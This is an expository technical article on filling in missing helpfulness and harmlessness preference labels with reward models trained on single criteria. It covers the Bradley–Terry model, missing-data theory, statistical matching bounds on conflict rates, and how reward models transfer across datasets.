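# Filling in missing preference labels with reward models trained on a single criterion

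## Preference data in which most pairs are judged on one criterion

Developers of chat assistants train language models partly on comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. The prompt and its two responses are a preference pair, and the recorded choice is a preference label. Each label records which response is better on a particular criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

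A developer who wants an assistant to be both helpful and harmless would like to know which response in each pair is better on each criterion. Published datasets often lack some of these labels, typically because one set of pairs is labeled for helpfulness and a different set for harmlessness. One remedy, called imputation, is to train a model on the pairs labeled for a criterion and use its predictions as labels for the other pairs.

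### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model makes these predictions. It takes a prompt and one response and returns a numerical score for that response. Developers usually build one by taking an existing language model and adding a layer that converts its internal representation of the end of the response into the score. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) also uses this construction.

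A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns scores into predictions about preferences. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The margin is 1.5, and the formula gives A a probability of about 82% of being the preferred response. Equal scores give 50%, and a margin of 3 gives about 95%.

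During training, the developer knows which response the annotator chose and adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The calculation uses only the margin between the two scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, point out that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every prediction unchanged. A single score, such as 2.0, therefore has no fixed meaning across prompts, although the difference between two scores for the same prompt does.

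### Why one overall label is not enough

Developers could avoid missing labels by asking annotators for a single overall verdict, but the trade-off between criteria built into that verdict can't be changed afterwards. Separate scores for each criterion keep the trade-off adjustable. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) multiply each criterion's score by a weight, add the results and prefer the response with the higher total. Suppose a refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, while a compliant answer scores 0.7 and 0.1. With equal weights, the refusal wins by 0.55 to 0.40. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the compliant answer wins by 0.58 to 0.34. Gupta and colleagues vary the weights during training and state them in the prompt, so that a single policy (the language model in training)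 learns to respond to different weightings.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a toy experiment that trained policies on two objectives without separate labels for each. Policies trained on labels from one objective ignored the other. Training only on pairs where both objectives agreed left out every conflict between them, and training on labels from a fixed weighted sum tied the policy to that weighting. All three methods missed large parts of the range of good compromises.

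There is also some evidence from real data. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) trained each of three models twice, once with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and once with a single combined label. With separate labels, win rates against the untrained models were 3 to 6 percentage points higher for helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 points higher for harmlessness. The training algorithm changed along with the labels, so these gains may not be due to the labels alone.

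Judging n pairs separately on K criteria takes n × K labels, so the cost of labeling grows in proportion to the number of criteria. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, treat each combination of a pair and a criterion as a label that can be bought separately, so the problem is to select which labels to buy.

### How the main datasets came to have their labels

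The clearest case of missing labels is the data that the AI company Anthropic collected for its early assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate sets. In both, crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two possible responses at each turn and chose one to continue with. For the helpfulness set, they asked for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* response, so anyone who wants a harmlessness label has to reverse the recorded choice.

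The helpfulness set has about 118,000 comparisons and the red-teaming set about 44,000. Neither set has labels for the other's criterion. The sets also differ in their requests and in the models that wrote the responses. About 74,000 of the helpfulness comparisons involved later, improved models, compared with only 2,000 of the red-teaming ones. Because each conversation continued from the chosen response, helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse.

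Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but the detailed guidance for the helpfulness task said that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. The helpfulness labels in this set therefore also reflect harmlessness slightly.

Gupta and colleagues say that separate sets of this kind are normal, and that collecting good labels on several criteria is laborious and probably expensive even when an AI system does the judging. Several groups have still collected such labels, dividing the work between people and models in quite different ways.

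For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues had human annotators judge the same pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. OpenAI's model GPT-4 gave the annotators a recommended label and an analysis, which they weighed against the responses themselves. The full collection has 166,800 preference records, some with separate labels for the two criteria and some with a combined label.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and used GPT-4, with no human raters, to rate every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt at once, to keep its ratings consistent.

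For the chip company Nvidia's *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) employed about 200 people to rate some 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To get reliable ratings for its successor, HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues engaged about 1,000 annotators, required at least three for each response and discarded roughly half of all annotations. The remaining annotations covered 10,681 pairs. Agreement between annotators on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 during the project, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.43, so human labels can also be an unreliable reference.

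Few preference datasets have human labels on several criteria. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one in which two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes HelpSteer2 as one of the few good human-labelled datasets with several criteria. In its experiments with a small base model, HelpSteer2's 20,000 samples produced a better reward model than 240,000 GPT-labelled samples from UltraFeedback. Labelling with a general-purpose model is thus a cheap way to fill the gaps, but the quality is somewhat lower than with human labels.

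UltraFeedback and HelpSteer contain ratings of single responses, so a developer has to label pairs by checking which response has the higher rating. This loses information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that ratings of 1 and 5 produce the same label as ratings of 2 and 3. Ties produce no label, although people often prefer one of the tied responses. When annotators compared HelpSteer2 responses directly, Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

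### The label table

All of this data fits in one table, with a row for each pair and a column for each criterion. Here, each row instead stands for a block of pairs, and the entries show who supplied the labels.

| Pairs | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Truthfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness set | people | *empty* | *empty* | *empty* |
| Anthropic, red-teaming set | *empty* | people (choice reversed) | *empty* | *empty* |
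| PKU-SafeRLHF, separately labelled pairs | people with GPT-4 advice | people with GPT-4 advice | *empty* | *empty* |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings | *empty* | GPT-4 ratings | *empty* |
| HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 | human ratings | *empty* | *empty* | human ratings |

Twelve of the twenty blocks are empty, even though three of the five rows come from projects that set out to cover several criteria. The gaps are not random, because labels are missing for whole blocks rather than scattered pairs, and the pairs in an empty block differ systematically from those in the filled blocks of the same column.

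Columns with the same heading may also record judgments on different criteria. Anthropic instructed its workers to treat a polite refusal of a highly inappropriate request as the better response, whereas GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback responses for helpfulness against a written scale.

### Filling the empty blocks

The imputation procedure works on one column at a time.

1. The developer takes the pairs that have labels in that column, the source pairs, and trains a reward model on them with the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is a narrowly trained reward model, since it has learned from labels for one criterion only.
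2. The reward model scores both responses in each pair that lacks a label, the target pairs. Subtracting one score from the other gives a margin.
3. The developer converts each margin into an imputed label. The simplest rule declares the higher-scoring response the winner. Other rules keep the predicted probability, or leave the cell empty when the margin is small.
4. After repeating this for the other columns, the developer trains the policy on the completed table.

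With Anthropic's data, the procedure needs two reward models. One is trained on the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and labels the 44,000 red-teaming pairs for helpfulness. The other is trained on the red-teaming comparisons and labels the helpfulness pairs for harmlessness. Half of all the labels are then imputed, including nearly three quarters of the harmlessness labels.

The third step matters because the simplest rule records strong and weak predictions as the same kind of label. A margin of 2.0 corresponds to a predicted probability of 88%, while a margin of 0.1 corresponds to about 52%, which is close to chance.

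Researchers have used variants of this procedure for several years. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict nine attributes, five labeled in HelpSteer and four in Open Assistant, a volunteer-built dataset. They then used the model to annotate the Open Assistant responses on which they trained their assistant. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) describes training each reward model on its own dataset, then using the scores directly as margins while the policy trains on other pairs. In Gupta and colleagues' method, the policy generates two new responses at each step and the reward models for all criteria score them, so the method doesn't need a fixed set of target pairs.

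### Input shift and criterion shift

The quality of imputed labels depends on how accurate they are on the target pairs, and it is easy to measure something else by mistake. In one pair from PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, a user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how to pass the money through an intermediary. The other refuses, warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Suppose a reward model trained on helpfulness labels for everyday requests gives the bribery instructions the higher score.

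Checking whether the reward model is right to prefer the bribery instructions over the refusal requires a *helpfulness* label for the pair. The model is right if annotators following the helpfulness guidelines would also choose the bribery instructions, however unwelcome that answer is, and wrong if they would choose the refusal. This is a case of input shift, because the prompt and responses are unfamiliar but the criterion is the same as in training.

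The reward model's verdict can also be compared with a *harmlessness* label. The two disagree here because the refusal is clearly less harmful. But the model wasn't trained to predict harmlessness, so the disagreement doesn't show whether it judged helpfulness correctly. This mismatch between the training criterion and the label's criterion is called criterion shift. Cross-criterion accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model trained for one criterion matches human labels for another.

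In this case Ji and colleagues report the labels for both criteria, and the refusal won on both, so the imagined reward model would have made a real helpfulness error. In another pair from the same dataset, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both responses comply. The annotators found the first response more helpful and the second less harmful. A reward model that scores the first response higher is right about helpfulness but still disagrees with the harmlessness label. Harmlessness labels alone can't distinguish this correct helpfulness judgment from the error in the earlier pair.

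The second pair is a conflict, meaning that two criteria favour different responses. Conflicts limit what we can learn from cross-criterion accuracy. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on 70% of a set of pairs, a reward model that judges helpfulness perfectly will match only 30% of the harmlessness labels. Similar conflict rates are plausible in dialogue. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that reward models for two objectives systematically disagreed about the order of dialogue responses, although it compares two reward models, not two sets of human labels.

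Published results tend to mix the two kinds of shift because the labels needed to separate them are missing. Imputing helpfulness labels for Anthropic's red-teaming pairs is a problem of input shift, but those pairs have only harmlessness labels, so researchers can't check the imputed labels directly. When Bai and colleagues tested helpfulness-trained reward models against the harmlessness labels, accuracy fell far below chance. The two criteria may have conflicted, the models may have misjudged helpfulness, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers need pairs with human labels on both criteria. They can then hide the helpfulness labels, have the reward model predict them, and count the conflicts between criteria separately.

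## What must be true for a missing label to be recoverable

Whether a developer can recover a missing label depends largely on why it is missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps and analyse only the observed data.

### Why the labels are missing

Let x be the text of a preference pair (the prompt and both responses), and let L be the pair's label on one criterion. The text is always available, so only L can be missing. Statisticians distinguish three classes of missing data.

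| Class | Chance that L is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The same for every pair | The developer tosses a coin to decide which pairs go to annotators |
| Missing at random | May depend on x, but not on L among pairs with the same x | The developer sends pairs with long responses to annotators more often |
| Missing not at random | Depends on L even among pairs with the same x | Annotators record a choice only when they feel strongly about it |

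The name "missing at random" is misleading, because data that fit it can have very systematic gaps. Its definition also varies. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors apply the condition to every pattern that could have occurred.

Rubin showed that researchers can ignore the cause of missing data in likelihood and Bayesian analyses if the data are missing at random and the parameters governing which values are missing are distinct from those under study. When both conditions hold, a developer can fit a reward model to the existing labels without modelling why the others are missing.

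Researchers can prevent gaps in the data from depending on the unseen labels by choosing at random which labels to collect. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a researcher with a fixed budget who can buy a correct answer for an item, a cheaper preference between two AI-generated answers, or nothing. The researcher sets a probability for each option from what is already known about the item, without seeing the labels, and then draws at random.

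Preference datasets are also missing labels by design, but usually without a random draw. For example, Anthropic's red-team pairs had no chance of getting a helpfulness label. Rässler (2004), in *Data Fusion*, treats gaps between separate surveys as missing at random, or even completely at random, because the survey design causes them. That is reasonable for two random samples of the same population, but Anthropic's two sets contain different kinds of conversation, so their labels are not missing completely at random. "Missing at random" is more plausible, since the worker's task determined which label to collect before anyone had judged the responses, and the text usually reveals the task.

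In one step of Anthropic's data collection, whether a label was missing did depend on the label itself. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference. Suppose 100 workers judge the same pair. Forty clearly prefer response A, ten clearly prefer B, and the other fifty barely have a preference and split evenly. In total, 65% prefer A. Without the weak preferences, the figure is 80%, and a reward model trained on the remaining labels would learn to score A about 1.39 higher than B instead of 0.62. It would still rank the two responses correctly, but it would overestimate how often workers prefer A.

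### Two conditions for a valid imputed label

For imputation across datasets, two conditions together are enough.

- **Same labelling rule:** P(L = 1 | x, source) = P(L = 1 | x, target). Given the same prompt and responses, annotators in both datasets would choose response 1 equally often.
- **Coverage:** any x that can occur among the target pairs can also occur among the source pairs.

If both hold, the developer can estimate the label probabilities from the source pairs and apply them to the target pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (*Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, 2025) derive a similar result from causal inference, where the corresponding assumptions are "unconfoundedness" and "positivity". They note that these assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

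Missing at random is closely related to the first condition, since it means that labelled and unlabelled pairs with the same text have the same distribution of labels, but it doesn't guarantee coverage. If no red-team pair has a helpfulness label, the labels can still be missing at random in Rubin's sense, yet the developer has no helpfulness labels to train on for that kind of text. The reward model then has to extrapolate from other pairs, and the accuracy of its predictions depends on its assumptions.

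Literal coverage is impossible because the same prompt and pair of responses almost never recur word for word. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, correctness and tone, determines how people judge a response. Coverage then requires only that the source pairs include every combination of these features found in the target pairs.

### When raters follow different rules

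Different instructions to raters can violate the first condition. Anthropic's guidance counted polite refusals of highly inappropriate requests as helpful, but *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defined helpfulness as independent of harmlessness. In the paper's example, a detailed and accurate answer to a request for instructions to make methamphetamine counts as both helpful and extremely harmful.

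When a pair contains such an answer and a polite refusal, the two sets of instructions favour different responses. A reward model that learned Anthropic's rule perfectly would give such a pair the wrong helpfulness label under the BeaverTails rule, and training on more Anthropic data would make it repeat that error more consistently. This is a criterion shift, because the two datasets use the same column heading for different criteria.

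BeaverTails takes many of its prompts from Anthropic's red-team data and has human helpfulness labels for the responses, so it could be used to test imputed helpfulness labels for red-team pairs. But a bad score for an Anthropic-trained reward model would be easy to misread, because the cause could be the unfamiliar requests or BeaverTails' different definition of helpfulness.

Survey statisticians have the same difficulty. A chapter on statistical matching from the US National Academies gives the example of two files that record income, only one of which includes interest and dividends. An analyst can sometimes add or remove these components before combining the files. It's harder to remove the effect of an instruction about refusals from a recorded choice.

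The condition can also fail when different raters follow identical instructions. Bai and colleagues regularly sent high-priority tasks to about 30 selected workers, while a second group from the general pool mainly did red-teaming. If the groups had different tastes, a reward model trained on one group's helpfulness labels would not predict what the other would have chosen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar problem with medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. A model trained on everyone's choices could wrongly predict that other users also prefer technical answers when they ask specialised questions.

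The developer has to decide whose judgment the missing label should represent. Imputation can at best recover the label the source annotators would have chosen under their own instructions.

### When the source pairs don't cover the target

A helpfulness model's training data may cover red-team prompts poorly, because red-teamers try to write requests that ordinary users rarely make. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) asked participants to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". A dataset built from requests for recipes, summaries and advice contains few comparisons between a refusal and a detailed answer to a dangerous question.

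Bai and colleagues suggested that helpfulness workers try some "sensitive/bad-seeming tasks", such as rewriting an angry email full of curse words to be friendly. Pairs like these provide some overlap, although softening an email is very different from planning a crime.

Partial coverage already causes errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback's ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labeled pairs using a weighted sum of the two ratings, with a quarter of the weight on truthfulness, and trained reward models on 15,000 pairs without giving the ratings as input. They varied the correlation between the two qualities across training sets. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

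With no correlation in training, accuracy was 69.3% on the matching pairs and 64.5% on the conflicts. With a correlation of 0.9, it was 67.6% and 57.8%. Accuracy on familiar pairs therefore barely changed, while accuracy on conflicts fell by almost seven points. The reason is that strongly correlated data contain few conflicts, and only conflicts reveal the relative weight of the two qualities. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the share of conflicts is

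1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation. That gives 50% at a correlation of zero, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so this is a realistic problem.

A second experiment used Anthropic's two sets, with synthetic labels for the criterion each set lacked. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 examples and varied how many were labeled on their set's original criterion. When all of them were, as in the original data, the models scored 64–68% on new examples with the same combinations of set and criterion, but only 54–55% on the opposite combinations, such as helpfulness labels for red-team pairs. When half of the training examples had the opposite combinations, accuracy on those combinations reached 60–64%. Even when only 10% did, the best model reached 59% on them.

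Poor coverage should produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that coverage caused the whole drop. The original labels came from people and the added ones were synthetic, so the labelling rule probably changed as well. The models were also just small networks trained on fixed text representations from an existing language model, and a fully trained reward model might generalise better.

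### Two labels that nobody recorded together

The completed table can be wrong about how the criteria relate to each other even if both conditions hold and the reward models predict the probability of each label perfectly. This is because no pair of responses in the data has human labels for more than one criterion.

National statistical offices call this problem statistical matching, or data fusion. One survey might record household spending and another income, while both record age, occupation and household size. The surveys cover different households, so nobody has observed spending and income together. D'Orazio, Di Zio and Scanu (2006) give the general form in *Statistical Matching for Categorical Data*. One file contains X and Y, the other contains X and Z, and the analyst wants the joint distribution of all three. For preference data, X is the text, Y the helpfulness label and Z the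 harmlessness label.

D'Orazio and colleagues explain that even knowing exactly how X relates to Y and to Z generally doesn't determine the joint distribution of all three, because many different populations would produce the same two files. The exception is when X completely determines Y or Z.

Preference labels vary a great deal even when the text is fixed. In the larger BeaverTails release, Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other on 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. If every pair were equally contentious, 62% agreement would mean that about 75% of annotators preferred one response and 25% preferred the other.

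The usual way out is to assume conditional independence. This means that once the text is fixed, knowing which response won on helpfulness gives no further information about which won on harmlessness:

P(Y, Z | X) = P(Y | X) × P(Z | X)

Using a separate reward model to fill each column, and drawing each label independently from its predicted probability, builds this assumption into the table. Conti, Marella and Scanu, in *Uncertainty Analysis in Statistical Matching*, say it is usually wrong for survey data. The error can't be detected from the separate files, because they fit the assumption equally well whether it is true or false.

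### How wide the range can be

Take 100 pairs that look alike to both reward models. Response 1 wins on criterion A in 70% of them and on criterion B in 60%. Let h be the share in which it wins on both. Results known as the Fréchet inequalities, which Conti and colleagues use to measure uncertainty in matching, limit h to

max(0, 0.7 + 0.6 − 1) ≤ h ≤ min(0.7, 0.6)

so h lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The conflict rate is 0.7 + 0.6 − 2h, since subtracting h from each figure leaves the pairs in which response 1 wins on that criterion only. It can therefore be anything from 10% to 70%. Under independence, h is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the conflict rate is 46%.

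| Case | Response 1 wins on both | Wins on A only | Wins on B only | Wins on neither | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest conflicts | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10% |
| Independence | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 46% |
| Most conflicts | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70% |

All three rows match the known figures of 70% and 60%. A million more labels each for A and B would make those figures more precise but wouldn't help identify the correct row.

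If the developer gives each label to the higher-scoring response, the table becomes even less realistic. Response 1 scores higher on both criteria, so it would win both labels in all 100 pairs and the conflict rate would be zero, which is impossible. If people had labelled A and only the labels for B were imputed, the conflict rate would be 30%, whatever the true rate.

Those imputed labels could still have the highest possible accuracy. Rässler repeats an example of Rubin's in which 9,000 of 10,000 coin tosses are missing and the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Filling every gap with heads gets 60% of them right, but makes the coin appear to land heads 96% of the time. Filling each gap with heads with a probability of 60% gets only 52% right, but preserves the overall rate. Accuracy on individual labels is therefore a poor guide to whether the completed data have the right distribution.

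*Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with judgments missing for some annotators rather than for some criteria. It filled in these judgments on six datasets about topics such as politeness and offensive language. One of its main methods reduced the variance between annotators on every dataset, which removed real disagreement. Training on the imputed data also tended to make predictions worse.

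### Why trade-offs depend on the joint distribution

A pair contains information about how much helpfulness to give up for harmlessness only when the two criteria favor different responses, because the developer then has to decide which criterion should take priority. In the example, there could be as few as 10 such conflicts or as many as 70. A developer who selects conflicts for training, or uses their frequency to decide how much effort the trade-off deserves, could be badly misled by the figure that assumes independence.

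Some methods depend less on the joint distribution. A weighted sum uses only each response's separate scores on the two criteria, not the probability that the same response wins on both. A rule such as "prefer response 1 only if it wins on both criteria" does depend on that probability, which here could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

### How far the text can help

Conditional independence is more plausible for preference data than for many surveys. Age and occupation leave out most of what determines a household's spending, whereas the prompt and responses are nearly everything annotators see. Many links between helpfulness and harmlessness also come from visible features of the text, such as whether a response is a refusal.

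Suppose the 100 pairs contain two equally large groups. In one, response 1 is the more cautious response and wins 50% of the time on helpfulness and 95% on harmlessness. In the other, it is the more compliant response and wins 90% of the time on helpfulness and 25% on harmlessness. The averages are still 70% and 60%, but applying the same bounds within each group narrows the range of possible overall conflict rates from 10–70% to 55–70%. Assuming independence within each group gives an overall conflict rate of 60%, compared with 46% when independence is assumed across all 100 pairs.

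More detailed features therefore narrow the range and can correct the independence estimate, if the reward models use them. A model trained only on everyday helpfulness comparisons may not use a feature that is crucial for harmlessness.

A shared variable can predict two unmatched variables well and still leave the correlation between them uncertain. In an example from Rässler, the shared variable has a correlation of 0.9 with one and 0.8 with the other, and the correlation between those two could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. Rässler recommends exploring such ranges with multiple imputation, which fills in each missing value several times.

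Outside knowledge can narrow the range too. D'Orazio and colleagues use logical constraints, such as the rule that nobody can be both ten years old and married. When each label has only two possible values, ruling out one combination determines the joint distribution. If response 1 could never win on B while losing on A, the conflict rate in the original example would have to be 10%. Such firm rules are hard to justify for preferences, since people can usually find some reason to choose either response.

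Even a perfect description of the text can't account for correlations between labels that come from differences among annotators. Suppose response 1 is longer and half of the annotators like long responses. Those annotators choose response 1 90% of the time on each criterion, while the others choose it 50% of the time on A and 30% on B. The averages are again 70% and 60%. If each annotator judges both criteria, and the two judgments are independent within each group, the conflict rate is 34%. If the judgments were independent across all annotators, it would be 46%.

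A halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a response improves its ratings on every criterion, would also reduce the number of conflicts. This could have occurred in BeaverTails, because Ji and colleagues asked the same annotators to rank responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness and showed them labels marking each response as safe or unsafe. Those labels could have influenced the helpfulness rankings despite the instruction to treat the criteria separately.

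If two people, chosen independently and at random, each judged one criterion without consulting each other, their labels would be independent given the text, and none of this would arise. Before estimating a conflict rate, the developer therefore has to decide whether the rate should describe trade-offs within one person's judgment or disagreement between separate panels.

A developer collecting preference data can pay to have the same pairs labelled on both criteria, whereas survey analysts can rarely obtain a file that records both of their missing variables together. Labelling about 400 randomly chosen target pairs this way would be enough to estimate how often the two criteria conflict to within roughly five percentage points, without assuming independence.

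## Reward models applied to pairs from another dataset

A reward model can be less accurate on pairs from another dataset even if the annotators of both datasets would apply the same criterion, because a cue that identifies the better response in the pairs it was trained on may be useless or misleading in the new pairs.

### What changes between datasets

Whether a feature of a response is good or bad can depend on the type of prompt. In red-team pairs, a detailed step-by-step answer is usually the harmful one. A harmlessness model trained only on those pairs could learn to penalise detail itself, even in answers to cooking questions, where the user wants it.

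Responses also have features typical of the language models that wrote them, such as stock phrases, formatting and mistakes. If one model wrote most of the weaker responses in the source pairs, a reward model can learn to recognise that model's phrases instead of the faults that annotators disliked. The target pairs may contain no responses from that model.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferred responses average 56 tokens (word fragments) in Anthropic's helpfulness set, 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3, a later dataset in Nvidia's series. In all three, the preferred response is the longer one in 56–59% of pairs. In three harmlessness datasets, it is longer in only 34–43%. A reward model that simply preferred longer responses would therefore lose little accuracy when moved from one of these helpfulness datasets to another, but it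 would do worse than guessing on harmlessness labels.

A polished response can mislead a reward model more severely. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The models chose the better response in 79–96% of pairs from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction-following. They chose it in only 21–41% of pairs from the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse response looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these results suggest that the models relied on surface cues that favored the worse response.

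Finally, datasets differ in the margin between the two responses' true scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses the fact that a reward model still ranks a pair correctly when its error in estimating this margin is smaller than the margin itself. An error of 0.5 can't reverse a pair with a true margin of 2, but it can reverse one with a true margin of 0.3. The same reward model will therefore look more accurate on a dataset with large margins than on one with small margins.

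Raw accuracy on the target pairs is therefore hard to interpret. In Le and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness labels scored 72.5% on new pairs from the same dataset and 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose pairs are evidently easier or more consistently labelled. Comparing the model with one trained on the target dataset's own labels is a fairer measure of transfer.

### Changing the text and keeping the labels

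Researchers can hold the criterion fixed by rewriting the text of labelled pairs and keeping the original labels. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) did this by translating pairs from three forums in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) into Korean, Thai and Chinese. SHP is a dataset of Reddit questions with pairs of answers, labelled according to readers' votes.

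Reward models trained on the English pairs averaged 62% on the translated test pairs, while models trained on translated pairs averaged 66%. Both groups were tested on the same pairs, so translation errors can't explain the difference. The change of language lowered the average by about four percentage points.

In a second experiment, a language model rewrote the training pairs in clean, formal prose, while the test pairs kept their original slang and spelling mistakes. Reward models trained on the rewritten pairs averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 73% for models trained on the original text.

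Wu and Choudhury recovered much of this loss without any target labels. They added a second output to the reward model and trained it to tell source text from target text, while adjusting the underlying language model to make the two indistinguishable. They also continued to train the ordinary scoring output on the source labels. This raised average accuracy to 66% on the translations, which closed the gap, and to 70% on the informal text, which closed about half of the gap there.

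The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that one true scoring function applies to both source and target. The method helped much less when the source was short fragments of arguments and the target was whole student essays. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56, while a model trained on essay scores reached 0.86. A good essay needs more than effective fragments, so the target scores probably measured something that the source scores didn't.

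In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with UltraFeedback. Ordinary reward models scored 75.2% on held-out pairs. Accuracy fell to 66.5% after GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, although the prompts and labels stayed the same. Some of this drop may come from labels that no longer fit the rewritten responses. If a response lost partly because it was clumsily written, a good paraphrase could fix the writing and make the old label wrong. Razin and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the rewritten pairs, which would have shown how large this effect was.

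### Scores from a policy's own probabilities

A developer who has already trained a policy on preferences could use it to label new pairs without building a separate reward model. The score of response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the trained policy's probability of producing the response, π_ref is the probability before training and β is a fixed constant. If β is 1 and training made a response four times as likely, its score is ln 4, or about 1.39. This is an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model has a separate scoring layer, like the reward models described so far.

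Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and use the same data and training loss. Earlier work found that implicit reward models generalise worse, and Razin and colleagues traced this to how each kind learns from a single pair.

In an explicit model, assuming that the internal representations stay fixed, a small training step changes the score of a new response in proportion to

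⟨h_new, h_preferred − h_rejected⟩

Here h is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent a prompt and response, and the brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two such lists point in similar directions. The new response gains if its representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Since representations largely reflect meaning, the new response needn't share any words with the preferred one to gain.

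An implicit reward model's score depends on the exact words of an answer. The probabilities of all possible next words sum to one, so making one word more likely lowers the total probability of the others. Training that favours answers beginning with "Certainly" can therefore lower the score of an answer beginning with "Absolutely", even though the two words mean the same.

Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple experiment. They asked whether a model agreed with various statements, and wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed. The agreeing responses were always preferred. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right. Training had pushed the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

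Larger experiments, averaged over six language models, gave a more mixed picture.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
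| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

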